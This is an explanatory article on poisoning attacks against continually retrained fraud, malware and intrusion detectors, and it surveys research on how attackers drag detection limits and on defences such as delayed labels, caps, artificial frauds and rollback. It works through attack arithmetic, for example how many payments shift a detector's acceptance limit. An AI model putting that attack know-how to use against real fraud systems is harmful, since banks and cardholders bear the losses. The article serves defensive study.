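A bank that updates its model faster learns sooner from the frauds it caught, but the frauds it missed also distort the next model sooner. Whether this helps the bank or the attacker depends on whether the bank retrains more often, forgets old payments sooner, or waits less time for disputes before using a payment's label.

### Dragging a running average

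The effect of forgetting is easiest to calculate for a detector much simpler than a fraud classifier. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a type of detector used to spot unusual network traffic. It stores the average c of n past data points and a fixed radius r. If a new point lies within r of the average, the detector accepts it and includes it in the average. It rejects any point further away without updating the average.

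An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant point can shift the average towards it. The best method is to submit a point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts the point, the average moves slightly, and the edge moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point a little closer to the target.

Suppose the detector monitors one customer's payment amounts. It has stored n = 20 payments with an average of €40, and its radius is €60, so it accepts anything up to €100. The attacker pays exactly €100. If the detector keeps all its old data, the average rises to €42.86 and the limit to €102.86, so the attacker pays €102.86 next.

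Each attack point lies a distance r from the current average. If the detector keeps everything, the k-th attack point is one of n + k points and moves the average by r / (n + k). After i attack points, the total shift is

r × (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)) ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

The steps get smaller because each new point counts for less as the data pile up. If the detector has a fixed window of n points, a new point always has the weight 1/n. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse in most detail, the detector makes room by removing a point at the current average, so every attack point moves the average by r/n, and the total shift is

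r × i/n

The table shows how many attack points it takes to move the average by a given distance.

| Shift | All data kept | Fixed window of n points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1.72n | n |
| 2 radii | 6.4n | 2n |
| 3 radii | 19n | 3n |
| 5 radii | 147n | 5n |

In the example, an attacker needs about 35 payments to raise the limit from €100 to €160 if the detector keeps all past data, and 20 if it keeps only a fixed window. Forgetting old data reduces the number of payments needed, and the difference grows quickly the further the attacker raises the limit.

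A bank's sliding window helps the attacker even more because it removes, one by one, the oldest payments, which lie around the original average and limit how far it moves. The same calculation gives a shift of r × (e^(i/n) − 1) after i attack points, for i up to n, so moving the average by one radius takes only about 0.69n points.

Kloft and Laskov also tested a window that removes the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, the average still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. With many dimensions, this rule was less secure than the fixed window in the table. On real web traffic, with 250 stored requests and 20 kinds of real attack, the average moved about half as fast as the fixed-window formula predicts, but the shift still grew linearly with the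 number of attack points.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Normally genuine points keep arriving and pull the average back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points and D the distance, in radii, that the average has moved. An attack point pushes the average outwards by 1/n of a radius, and a genuine point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so the average can never be expected to move further than

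D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the average by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 20%, the limit is 0.25 radii, and moving the average by a full radius requires supplying half the data. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and an attacker who supplied 5% of 500,000 new ones, the average followed the predicted path closely.

The window's length affects how quickly the average reaches this limit, but not the limit itself. With a window of n points, an attacker with a 5% share moves the average 95% of the way there after about 3.2n new points. That takes 22 days if the window holds a week of data and about six months if it holds 60 days. A detector that kept all its data would have the same limit but take about 22n new points to get as close.

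The limit also assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point. Once the average has moved, it may start to reject genuine points on the far side, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of genuine points, it returns to an earlier safe state. The limit then becomes

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

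For ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063 radii, slightly more than without rejections.

### From an average to a fraud classifier

The limit is very small for an average over all of a bank's traffic. A gang that makes 30 of 160,000 daily payments has a share of about 0.02% and could move that average by no more than 0.0002 radii. But profile features are averages over one customer's payments, where a thief's share can be large. If a thief makes two of a customer's twelve payments in a month, the share is a sixth and the limit is 0.2 radii. A fraudster who warms up an account they control makes all of its payments, so there is no limit.

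A classifier's training data lie between these extremes. A random forest classifies a payment by the training examples that resemble it, so the gang's influence depends on its share of similar payments. If 300 of 2,000 similar payments are the gang's missed frauds, that share is 15%, even though the gang makes up a tiny part of the bank's traffic.

Fraud classifiers also differ from the simple detector in ways that help the bank. A classifier trains on the frauds that investigators catch, with the correct label, whereas the detector learns nothing from the points it rejects. Disputes can also correct the labels of missed frauds, while the detector never removes an attack point for being malicious. Kloft and Laskov also assume the attacker always knows the detector's exact state. They consider this realistic for network traffic, which an intruder can often intercept, but a card thief sees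 only approvals and refusals.

In a network intrusion, the points that drag the average only prepare for the real attack. A thief with a stolen card, however, steals about €2,570 through the 20 payments that raise the limit from €100 to €160, and may have no reason to go further. Deliberate dragging makes more sense for a fraudster who is building up an account for one large theft.

### Weekly and two-weekly retraining

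A bank can choose how often to retrain separately from how much past data to use, since it can retrain every night on a year of payments. In their simulated attack on the Italian bank, Paladini and colleagues varied only the retraining interval. They gave older transfers less weight in training, with a fixed half-life of about 127 days, so a transfer from two months earlier still had 72% of the weight of a new one. The experiment therefore does not test whether reducing the weight of old data faster makes an attack easier.

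Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, except when the attacker had complete knowledge of the system. In that case, losses with the neural network were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining, depending on the attack plan, and €461,355 to €555,422 with two-weekly retraining. They describe this as almost double, but the average increase across the three plans was between 58% and 70%. The choice of victims is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the least profitable plan under weekly retraining yielded more than the most profitable one under two-weekly retraining.

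Part of the increase may come from the attack plan itself. The attacker waited for each retraining before making the next, larger set of transfers, so weekly retraining allowed about twice as many steps in two months. But this applied to all six detectors, and the other five did not lose noticeably more. The neural network may have been easier to exploit in small steps, or the other models may have gained enough from more frequent retraining to cancel the attacker's advantage. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

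In Lebichot and colleagues' tests on card payments, networks updated daily and weekly also performed almost equally well against ordinary fraud. Neither study gives a bank a strong reason to prefer one interval over the other, and neither varied how long the bank waited for labels.

### A theory of learning from poisoned batches

A newer theory covers models that learn from one batch of data after another. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a model that cannot look back at old batches, like the incrementally updated networks at Worldline. After each batch t, the model chooses new weights w that minimise

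(average error on batch t) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1})

where w_{t−1} are the previous weights and the matrix H_t sets the penalty for moving away from them. With a small H_t the model follows each batch closely, and with a large one it hardly changes, so H_t controls the speed of updating.

Hu and Duan study an attacker who knows the current model and the new batch, and can alter the batch within a budget. They ask whether the model's excess error over the best possible model still shrinks to zero as batches accumulate. The answer depends on how often the attacker strikes, how large the changes can be, and whether the changes push the model in a consistent direction or add noise that averages to zero.

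| Batches poisoned | Size of each attack | Direction | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of all batches | limited | consistent | no guarantee possible |
| A constant share of all batches | unlimited | consistent or random | no guarantee possible |
| A constant share of all batches | limited | random | yes |
| A fixed number in total | unlimited | consistent or random | yes, if the system discards suspicious updates |

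The "no guarantee" results mean that in some cases no choice of H_t makes the error vanish. When attacks are frequent and push in one direction, the system cannot distinguish them from real change, so a penalty strong enough to block the attacks also prevents the model from learning the real change.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose comparing each update with the previous one in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier batches. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system discards both updates because it cannot tell which batch was poisoned. With K poisoned batches out of T, the error bound grows in proportion to K²/T. Ten poisoned batches do little harm in the long run, since doubling T halves K²/T. If the attacker poisons one batch in ten, however, K²/T equals T/100, so the bound grows with every batch.

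They prove this for linear models in which the true relation between features and labels never changes and the attacker alters only labels. They also tested the method on image classifiers, with ten of 100 batches poisoned, and it detected all ten attacks. In one of the two tests, accuracy hardly dropped during the attacks, so monitoring accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect them. A rival method that trains on both stored and new examples resisted these ten attacks better than elastic weight consolidation did, but fared worse when attacks were frequent.

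Missed card frauds belong in the first row of the table because they enter the training data every night, and their wrong labels all push the model towards treating fraud as genuine. But the theorem does not imply a large error. For example, an attacker with a constant 5% share permanently shifts the running average by no more than 0.053 radii. The theorem also leaves out corrections from disputes.

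The defence against infrequent attacks would work poorly for card fraud. A sudden wave of a new kind of fraud can also cause an unusually large update, and the system would then discard the examples it most needs. Hu and Duan's assurance that the threshold rarely rejects clean batches holds only if the true relation stays the same, and a fraud wave changes it.

### Card fraud as a repeated game

Another line of research treats retraining as a game in which the bank and the fraudster take turns. In a 2017 project at the University of Virginia, Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar and Nathan Fogal applied the idea to real card payments. In each round, the fraudster picks the strategy that gets the most frauds past the current classifier, a logistic regression. The bank works out that strategy, assumes that future frauds will follow it, and retrains the classifier in advance to catch them.

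*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) found that classifiers retrained to anticipate fraudsters' strategy performed better than fixed ones. The gain depends on the bank predicting the right strategy, and real fraudsters may not choose their best option, either because they know too little about the classifier to find it or because they prefer a method that is easy to carry out.

*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* also reports an experiment in which a simulated fraudster learned by trial and error which payments would succeed. Small, regular changes to the classifier significantly reduced the fraudster's ability to find the best strategy, compared with a classifier that never changed. This is the clearest experimental support for frequent updating as a defence, whereas Lunghi and colleagues tested their more recent FRAUD-RLA attack only against fixed detectors.

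The result is compatible with Kloft and Laskov's. Frequent changes make it harder for a fraudster to find out what the classifier accepts, but a short memory makes it easier to change what the classifier accepts. A bank that retrains often on a long history gets some protection against both kinds of attack but adapts more slowly to new fraud.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, calculated the best strategy for a defender whose opponents adapt. They built a game from the public two-day extract of card payments by replacing each recorded fraud with an attacker who responds to the classifier. The defender chooses a probability of flagging each payment, so an attacker cannot be sure which payments will pass. The best strategy flags fewer payments as false alarms become more expensive. Roussillon and Loiseau also show that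 a defender who adjusts the classifier after every step can have very low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the best fixed classifier chosen with hindsight. This result depends on feedback after every step, which a bank does not get.

The most practical version of the game between attacker and bank is one that the bank simulates itself. In each round of the method in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), a program alters the raw fields of known frauds to lower their scores, recalculates the features that depend on those fields, and adds the altered frauds to the training data. The bank updates the model and starts the next round. On real card payments, this prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack. Because the simulated frauds have correct labels from the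 start, the bank can run as many rounds as it likes without waiting for disputes. However, the method prepares the model only for attacks that the program can generate.

### New fraud and undisputed payments

Against real fraudsters, the bank has to wait for labels, and the hardest part is choosing how long to wait. Suppose a gang starts making 100 frauds a day with a new method, and 200 genuine payments a day look just like them. The current model flags none of these 300 payments, so the bank learns about the frauds only from disputes, which we assume arrive at the same rate as fraud labels at Ant International.

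Two banks retrain their models every night. One uses payments from the latest 30 days and corrects their labels as disputes come in. The other waits 30 days before using a payment, so it trains on payments that are 30 to 60 days old. The table shows the fraud rate for payments of this kind implied by each bank's data. The true rate has been 33% since the gang started.

| Days since the gang started | Bank that does not wait | Bank that waits 30 days |
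|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 30 | 10.9% | 0% |
| 40 | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 18.1% |
| 60 | 10.9% | 25.2% |

The bank that waits has no examples of the new method for a month, during which the gang commits 3,000 frauds. The other bank starts learning within days, but its estimate never rises above 10.9% because its training data always include many recent frauds that nobody has disputed yet.

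Which bank catches the gang first depends on the score threshold for blocking payments. At a threshold of 5%, the bank that does not wait starts blocking the gang on day 20, and the bank that waits starts on day 35. At 20%, the bank that waits starts on day 53, and the other never does.

A gang could exploit either policy. If it changed its method every month, it would always be ahead of the bank that waits. It could keep using one method for much longer against the bank that does not wait. Investigators' feedback would help both banks' models learn faster, but only once the models flagged some of the gang's payments.

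## Protecting the retraining process

Both banks in the last example can address their weaknesses by controlling which labels enter the training data, how the model is trained on those labels, and whether a new model goes into service. They can also undo an update that turns out badly.

### Which labels to admit

Waiting for disputes removes most wrong labels but delays learning about new fraud. The bank can shorten this delay by using fraud labels as soon as disputes arrive. Because the lack of a dispute means little until weeks have passed, the bank should still wait until a payment is 30 days old before labeling it "genuine".

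Suppose the same gang makes 100 frauds a day among 200 similar genuine payments, and the bank trains on undisputed payments that are 30 to 60 days old, plus every fraud reported among the payments of the last 60 days. After 30 days of the gang's activity, the bank's data imply a fraud rate of 14% for such payments, compared with 11% for a bank that delays neither label and zero for one that delays both. After 40 days, the rates are 21%, 11% and 10%, respectively. With a blocking threshold of 20%, this bank stops the gang on day 39, two weeks before the bank that delays both labels.

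After 60 days the implied rate matches the true rate of 33%, but partly by luck, because the data contain 60 days of frauds and only 30 days of genuine payments, which offsets the frauds that nobody has reported yet. The calculation also leaves out changes in genuine spending. If a new online shop opened last week, the only labelled payments there would be disputed ones, and the classifier would learn to treat the whole shop as fraudulent for a month. The bank could reduce this problem by adding payments on cards that investigators have checked and cleared.

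A bank can also limit how far one customer's history moves the model. In the earlier example of a cardholder with ten purchases averaging €40, two undetected frauds of €100 raised the average to €50. If the bank counted each payment at no more than one and a half times the current average, the two frauds would raise it only to about €44, and a later €200 order would be 4.6 times the average instead of 4. However, honest customers who start to spend more would cause false alarms for longer. The cap also does little against account warming, where the fraudster makes all the payments and can raise the average step by step.

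The same idea works for training data if the bank limits the total weight of each customer's payments. In the simulated attack on the Italian bank, between 55 and 115 mislabelled frauds came from 30 victims. If the frauds on each account had together counted as one payment, the mislabelled frauds would have weighed no more than 30 payments. This limit would not affect a gang that used 300 stolen cards once each.

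### Why filters miss planted frauds

Another option is to search the training data for planted examples and remove them. Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters on the Italian bank's transfers. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that flags transfers it reproduces badly. The other measured how far each transfer lay from its nearest neighbours. Averaged over the three attack plans, the filters' effect on the amount stolen ranged from a 32% decrease to a 46% increase, with no consistent pattern across detectors or levels of attacker knowledge.

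The filters failed because the planted transfers looked normal. The attacker had matched their amounts and times to the victim's habits and discarded any that a surrogate model flagged as suspicious. Anomaly detection can remove crude poisoning, such as random data, but fraud that has already passed a fraud detector is likely to pass an anomaly filter too.

Filters that remove the examples a model fits worst can also remove correctly labelled examples of new fraud. Suppose the current classifier gives a new kind of fraud a score of 0.1. If nobody disputes the payment, it is labelled genuine and the error is only 0.1. If the cardholder disputes it, it is labelled fraud and the error is 0.9. The filter would keep the mislabelled payment and delete the correctly labelled one, which is the example most useful for training the next model.

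### Training on artificial frauds

A bank can produce transfers similar to the attacker's and label them correctly, instead of looking for the attacker's own. Paladini and colleagues did this in four steps at every retraining.

1. The bank trains a preliminary model on its usual data and any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. A program picks random genuine transfers made since the last retraining. It keeps the amount and time of each but changes details that a thief would struggle to copy, such as the recipient's account, the internet address and whether the customer confirmed the transfer by text message.
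3. The program recalculates the profile features and scores the altered transfers with the preliminary model. It discards those that the model flags.
4. The altered transfers that passed replace the originals in the training data, labelled as fraud, and the bank trains the final model.

In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account, confirmed by text message, becomes a €3,100 transfer at the same second to a Spanish account, from a different network and without confirmation. The method rests on the assumption that a thief can imitate how much and when a customer pays, but not everything else about the payment. This is plausible for stolen card details too, since the thief usually orders from another device and wants the goods sent elsewhere. In the earlier experiment on real card payments, a program altered known frauds to lower their scores. This method starts from honest payments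 instead, so it needs few examples of real fraud.

The table gives the average amount stolen over the three attack plans, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Artificial share of fraud examples | Stolen by an attacker with no knowledge | Stolen by an attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10% | €187,000 → €1,300 (−99%) | €424,000 → €102,000 (−76%) |
| Random forest | 30% | €55,000 → €3,800 (−93%) | €294,000 → €89,000 (−70%) |
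| Support vector machine | 50% | €291,000 → €25,000 (−91%) | €920,000 → €247,000 (−73%) |
| Logistic regression | 40% | €256,000 → €63,000 (−75%) | €673,000 → €295,000 (−56%) |
| Neural network | 20% | €267,000 → €114,000 (−57%) | €502,000 → €326,000 (−35%) |
| Active learning | 20% | €53,000 → €49,000 (−6%) | €274,000 → €207,000 (−24%) |

XGBoost lost nothing under any plan against an attacker who knew how the bank computed its features. The fully informed attacker still escaped detection entirely but found fewer transfers that would pass.

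Paladini and colleagues attribute the swings in the anomaly filters' results to the random choice of victims. If they are right, chance alone can change the average loss by a third or more, so the reductions of 6% and 24% for active learning and 35% for the neural network could be partly or wholly noise. The reductions of 70% or more are far too large to be explained this way. In one setting, the defended active learning system lost 32% more than the undefended one.

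The defence raised the false positive rate by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine transfers would then flag between 5.7% and 9.1%. At a card issuer with 160,000 payments a day, this would add between about 1,100 and 6,600 false alarms a day, when investigators can check 100 cards. The rate rises because honest customers also pay new recipients from new devices, and the artificial frauds train the model to flag that combination.

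A bank would have to raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, and the experiment does not show how much of the protection would remain. It also does not compare the defence with simply lowering an undefended detector's threshold until it raises as many false alarms. However, the extra alarms cannot fully explain the defence's gains, because as the share of artificial frauds grew, false alarms rose most steeply for the neural network, which was among the detectors that gained least.

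The defence also had an advantage in the test. The researchers chose the share of artificial frauds for each detector by measuring errors on transfers from their simulated attacker, then tested the defence against the same kind of attacker. A bank would have to choose the share without knowing who will attack it.

### Frauds that follow a first success

The defence worked mainly by stopping the first attempt. Against an attacker with no or partial knowledge, it reduced the median time until the bank detected a fraud from as long as 16 days to between two and five days. Once a fraud had passed, later ones were still hard to catch. When a partly informed attacker used the greedy plan against the support vector machine, the defence reduced the total stolen by 68%, but the weekly growth in thefts rose from 83% to 256%. That growth rate is based on few accounts, because the bank caught the attack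 on 86 of 90 victims.

Paladini and colleagues conclude that the first success poisons the system, which then becomes used to the attacker's behaviour. Another reason is that their training data contained few examples of thefts that grow. The attacker planned to raise the amount by 75% to 175% from one round to the next, but the artificial follow-up frauds kept the amounts of ordinary transfers. The researchers suggest generating follow-ups with rising amounts but did not test this. The classifier cannot do much about a history that already looks normal, so caps on profile features would address this weakness more directly.

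The researchers also trained the neural network on examples altered with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a defence taken from image recognition, but this did not work. Losses rose by 13% against an attacker with no knowledge and fell by 4% and 6% against better-informed ones, all well within the range of chance. The altered examples did not resemble anything a thief could produce through real transfers.

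### The importance of correct labels

Extra training examples help only if their labels are right, as one experiment unintentionally shows. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, attacked five models that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected household devices. In one attack, they flipped the labels of some training examples. To defend the models, they copied each example, applied the same attack to the copy, and trained the model on both.

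When the attacker flipped every label, the best defended model had an F1 score of 0.904, compared with 0.049 for the same model without the defence. But when there was no attack, the defence lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, in one case from 0.942 to 0.058. It also made four of the five worse when 40% of the labels were flipped.

A likely explanation is that the data had only two classes, since 0.942 and 0.058 add up to one. If the program made the extra copy from an example that the attacker had altered, flipping the label again restored the correct one. In that case, the defence added correct examples when every label had been flipped and wrong ones when there was no attack. A real defender does not know in advance that every label is wrong, and if they did, they could reverse the labels themselves.

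In the published results, several undefended models have the same precision and recall as a model that puts all traffic in the larger class. Such a model is 94% accurate but cannot tell an attack from normal traffic, a problem also familiar from fraud detection.

Malware detection offers a better test of how much correct labels help. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year of data, then updated it monthly with the true labels of the 400 apps it was least certain about. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one.

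In one setting the attacked apps never entered the training data. In another they replaced the original malware, so the simulated analyst received some of them and labeled them correctly. "Evaded" in the table is the share of malware that a detector would have caught without the attack but missed after it. The researchers averaged this share over months in the first setting and pooled it in the second, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. The F1 scores are percentages.

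| Detector | Evaded, attacked apps kept out of training | Evaded, attacked apps in training | F1, no attack | F1, attacked apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (DREBIN) | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 100% | 81% | 38.1 | 9.1 |
| Random forest | 100% | 80% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 100% | 55% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (DRMD) | 100% | 26% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
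| Monotone boosted trees (MonoGBT) | 0% | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Monotone set model (MalSets) | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on attacked apps helped some detectors a great deal and others hardly at all. The flexible models improved most, while the linear model never recovered. Even the reinforcement learning detector still scored well below its level without an attack. In a harder version, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence in its verdict was high enough that the app was unlikely to reach the analyst. This raised evasion for some detectors and lowered it for others.

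Banks should expect less from their own retraining than the malware study achieved. The analyst in that study labelled 400 apps a month, out of an average of about 4,700, and every label was correct. A bank that checks 100 cards a day out of 160,000 payments labels a far smaller share, and it records the frauds it misses as genuine. The malware result therefore supports the exploratory checks described earlier.

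### Models whose scores cannot fall

The last two detectors in the table are monotone, meaning that adding features to an app can never lower its malware score. Adding harmless code therefore cannot hide malicious code, and no attack evaded either detector. The constraint reduces accuracy because a monotone model cannot use a feature as evidence that an app is harmless. Monotone boosted trees had an F1 score of 23.9, compared with 38.1 for ordinary ones. MalSets, the design that Herzog and colleagues propose, scored 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the constraint.

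A bank could build a classifier in which a higher amount or more payments in the past hour never lower the fraud score. This rule would be harder to apply to a customer's history. Stopping account warming altogether would mean that past payments could never make a new one look safer. The classifier's profile features would then lose most of their value, and a regular customer's weekly order would look as risky as a stranger's.

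Monotone models protect against evasion but not against poisoning. Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps and so distort what the model learns. In card fraud, false disputes could have a similar effect.

### Keeping part of the defence hidden

On the Italian transfers, with the defence in place, the attacker who had a copy of the bank's XGBoost model stole about 77 times as much as the one who knew nothing. With the random forest, the ratio was 23. A bank therefore needs to protect the trained model more than the list of features, which many of its employees and suppliers may know.

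A bank can keep some protection if its model leaks, or if a gang manages to imitate it, by training a second classifier on different features and never letting it decide a payment. Suppose the first classifier uses the amount, the merchant and the time, and the second uses the device and the delivery address. A gang that adjusts its purchases until they pass learns only about the first. If such a purchase scores 0.05 on the first classifier and 0.8 on the second, the disagreement is suspicious, and the bank can send the card to an investigator.

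The second classifier stays hidden only while the gang cannot see its effects. If the bank used it to refuse payments, each refusal would give the gang information about it. If it only adds cards to the investigators' list, the gang notices later and cannot easily tell what caused the block. However, each classifier works with less information, and the extra checks take investigators' time. The arrangement also fails against a fraud whose features all look normal, because both classifiers score the payment as safe and so do not disagree.

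The simulations compare attackers who know nothing, something or everything about a single detector, so they measure the value of secrecy but do not test how well a hidden classifier would preserve it.

### Testing a new model before release

Before deploying a new model, a bank can compare it with the old one on payments whose labels the bank trusts. eBay learned how badly retraining had damaged its model from a control group of payments that it approved regardless of score. A bank without such a group can use payments old enough for nearly all disputes to have arrived, as long as neither model trained on them.

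An experiment on network intrusion detection shows that an overall score is not enough. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector in four stages, each with new types of traffic. To keep the detector from forgetting what it had learned, they also trained it on a stored sample of earlier traffic, much as a bank might retrain on old frauds. The simulated attacker could alter this stored sample but not the model.

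In the first attack, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label. Even when the detector stored only 1% of earlier traffic, its accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, about the same as that of a detector with no stored sample. Accuracy fell this far because normal traffic appeared only in the first stage, so the stored sample was the only later source of normal examples. A bank receives new genuine payments every day, so the same attack would mainly damage its detector's ability to recognize old frauds.

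The second attack was harder to notice. The attacker gave some stored examples a particular timing pattern and labelled them as normal traffic. Accuracy remained at 0.9992 with the smallest sample and 0.978 with the largest, so anyone checking only accuracy would have approved the model. Yet in six of nine measurements, between 95% and 100% of the malicious traffic with that pattern passed as normal. The other three measurements are unusable because the researchers' method of estimating the rate produced values above 100%.

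The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with card payments. Suppose a trusted sample of 100,000 payments contains 200 frauds, of which the old model catches 120. Ten of the 200 use one particular method, and the old model catches eight of those. If missed frauds in the training data have caused the new model to ignore that method completely, and nothing else has changed, it catches 112 frauds. The overall detection rate falls from 60% to 56%, which could easily be normal variation between nightly models, but a breakdown by method shows that detection of this one fell from eight in ten to none.

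To break down results by fraud method, a bank needs enough examples of each method, including those that fraudsters have abandoned. It can keep a fixed collection of old frauds for testing only, and add artificial frauds like those of Paladini and colleagues for methods that have few real examples. Testing on this collection would also show whether the model has forgotten how to detect older methods.

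A bank should compare each new model with one that stays fixed for several months, as well as with the previous night's model. If it uses only the previous night's model and accepts new models that catch up to 1% fewer frauds, a slow decline can pass every test. After 30 nights, the model could be catching 26% fewer frauds.

Trusted labels are old, so these tests reveal little about the newest frauds. Feedback labels are recent but biased towards the old model, because investigators checked only the cards that it ranked highest. A fairer trial would let each model choose half of the cards to check. A gap of five frauds per 100 checks would take about 27 days to exceed two standard errors if the daily difference in card precision between the models had a standard deviation of 0.13. That value is about the middle of the range that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found for card precision itself.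 A bank that retrains every night would have released 27 newer models by then. It can therefore use a live trial to judge a method of retraining, but it has to rely on stored payments to decide whether to release a single night's model.

### Undoing a bad update

If a model passes the tests but still turns out to be harmful, the bank can return to one trained before the trouble began. If disputes reveal a gang 60 days after its first payment, every model trained during those 60 days may have learned from its missed frauds. A bank with label delays like Ant International's would need to keep its models for at least four months.

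An old model catches less fraud, but the loss is bearable for a short time. In the earlier tests on card payments, outdated models found about three to five fewer frauds per 100 checks. A gang that has learned to get past the current model may cost the bank more than that.

Restoring the model does not remove the mislabelled payments from the training data, so the next retraining would reproduce the fault. The bank has to find payments that match the gang's method, correct their labels where it can and exclude those it cannot judge. It also has to recalculate the affected customers' profile features, or the restored model will keep comparing their new payments with averages that include the thief's purchases.

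Restoring an earlier version is harder for networks that learn incrementally, because a bank that deletes each day's payments after the update cannot retrain the restored network on the honest payments made since. The bank can save a copy of the network after every update, but returning to an old copy also discards everything useful the network learned afterwards.

The bank must also decide when to return to an earlier model. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard for the running average restores an earlier state when the detector rejects too many genuine points. This trigger can fail for a fraud classifier, because training on missed frauds makes the model more lenient, so false alarms fall as the damage grows. A drop in the share of known frauds that the model catches is a better trigger.

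All of this requires the stored payments and models to be intact. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the stored sample against tampering, searching it for anomalies and periodically rechecking its labels. They did not test any of these measures, and the search for anomalies would struggle with well-disguised examples, as the filters on the Italian transfers did. Protection against tampering is simpler, since a bank can record a digital fingerprint of each stored file and refuse to train if the file has changed. That stops an insider from changing old labels, but it does not correct frauds that were already mislabelled when the bank stored them.
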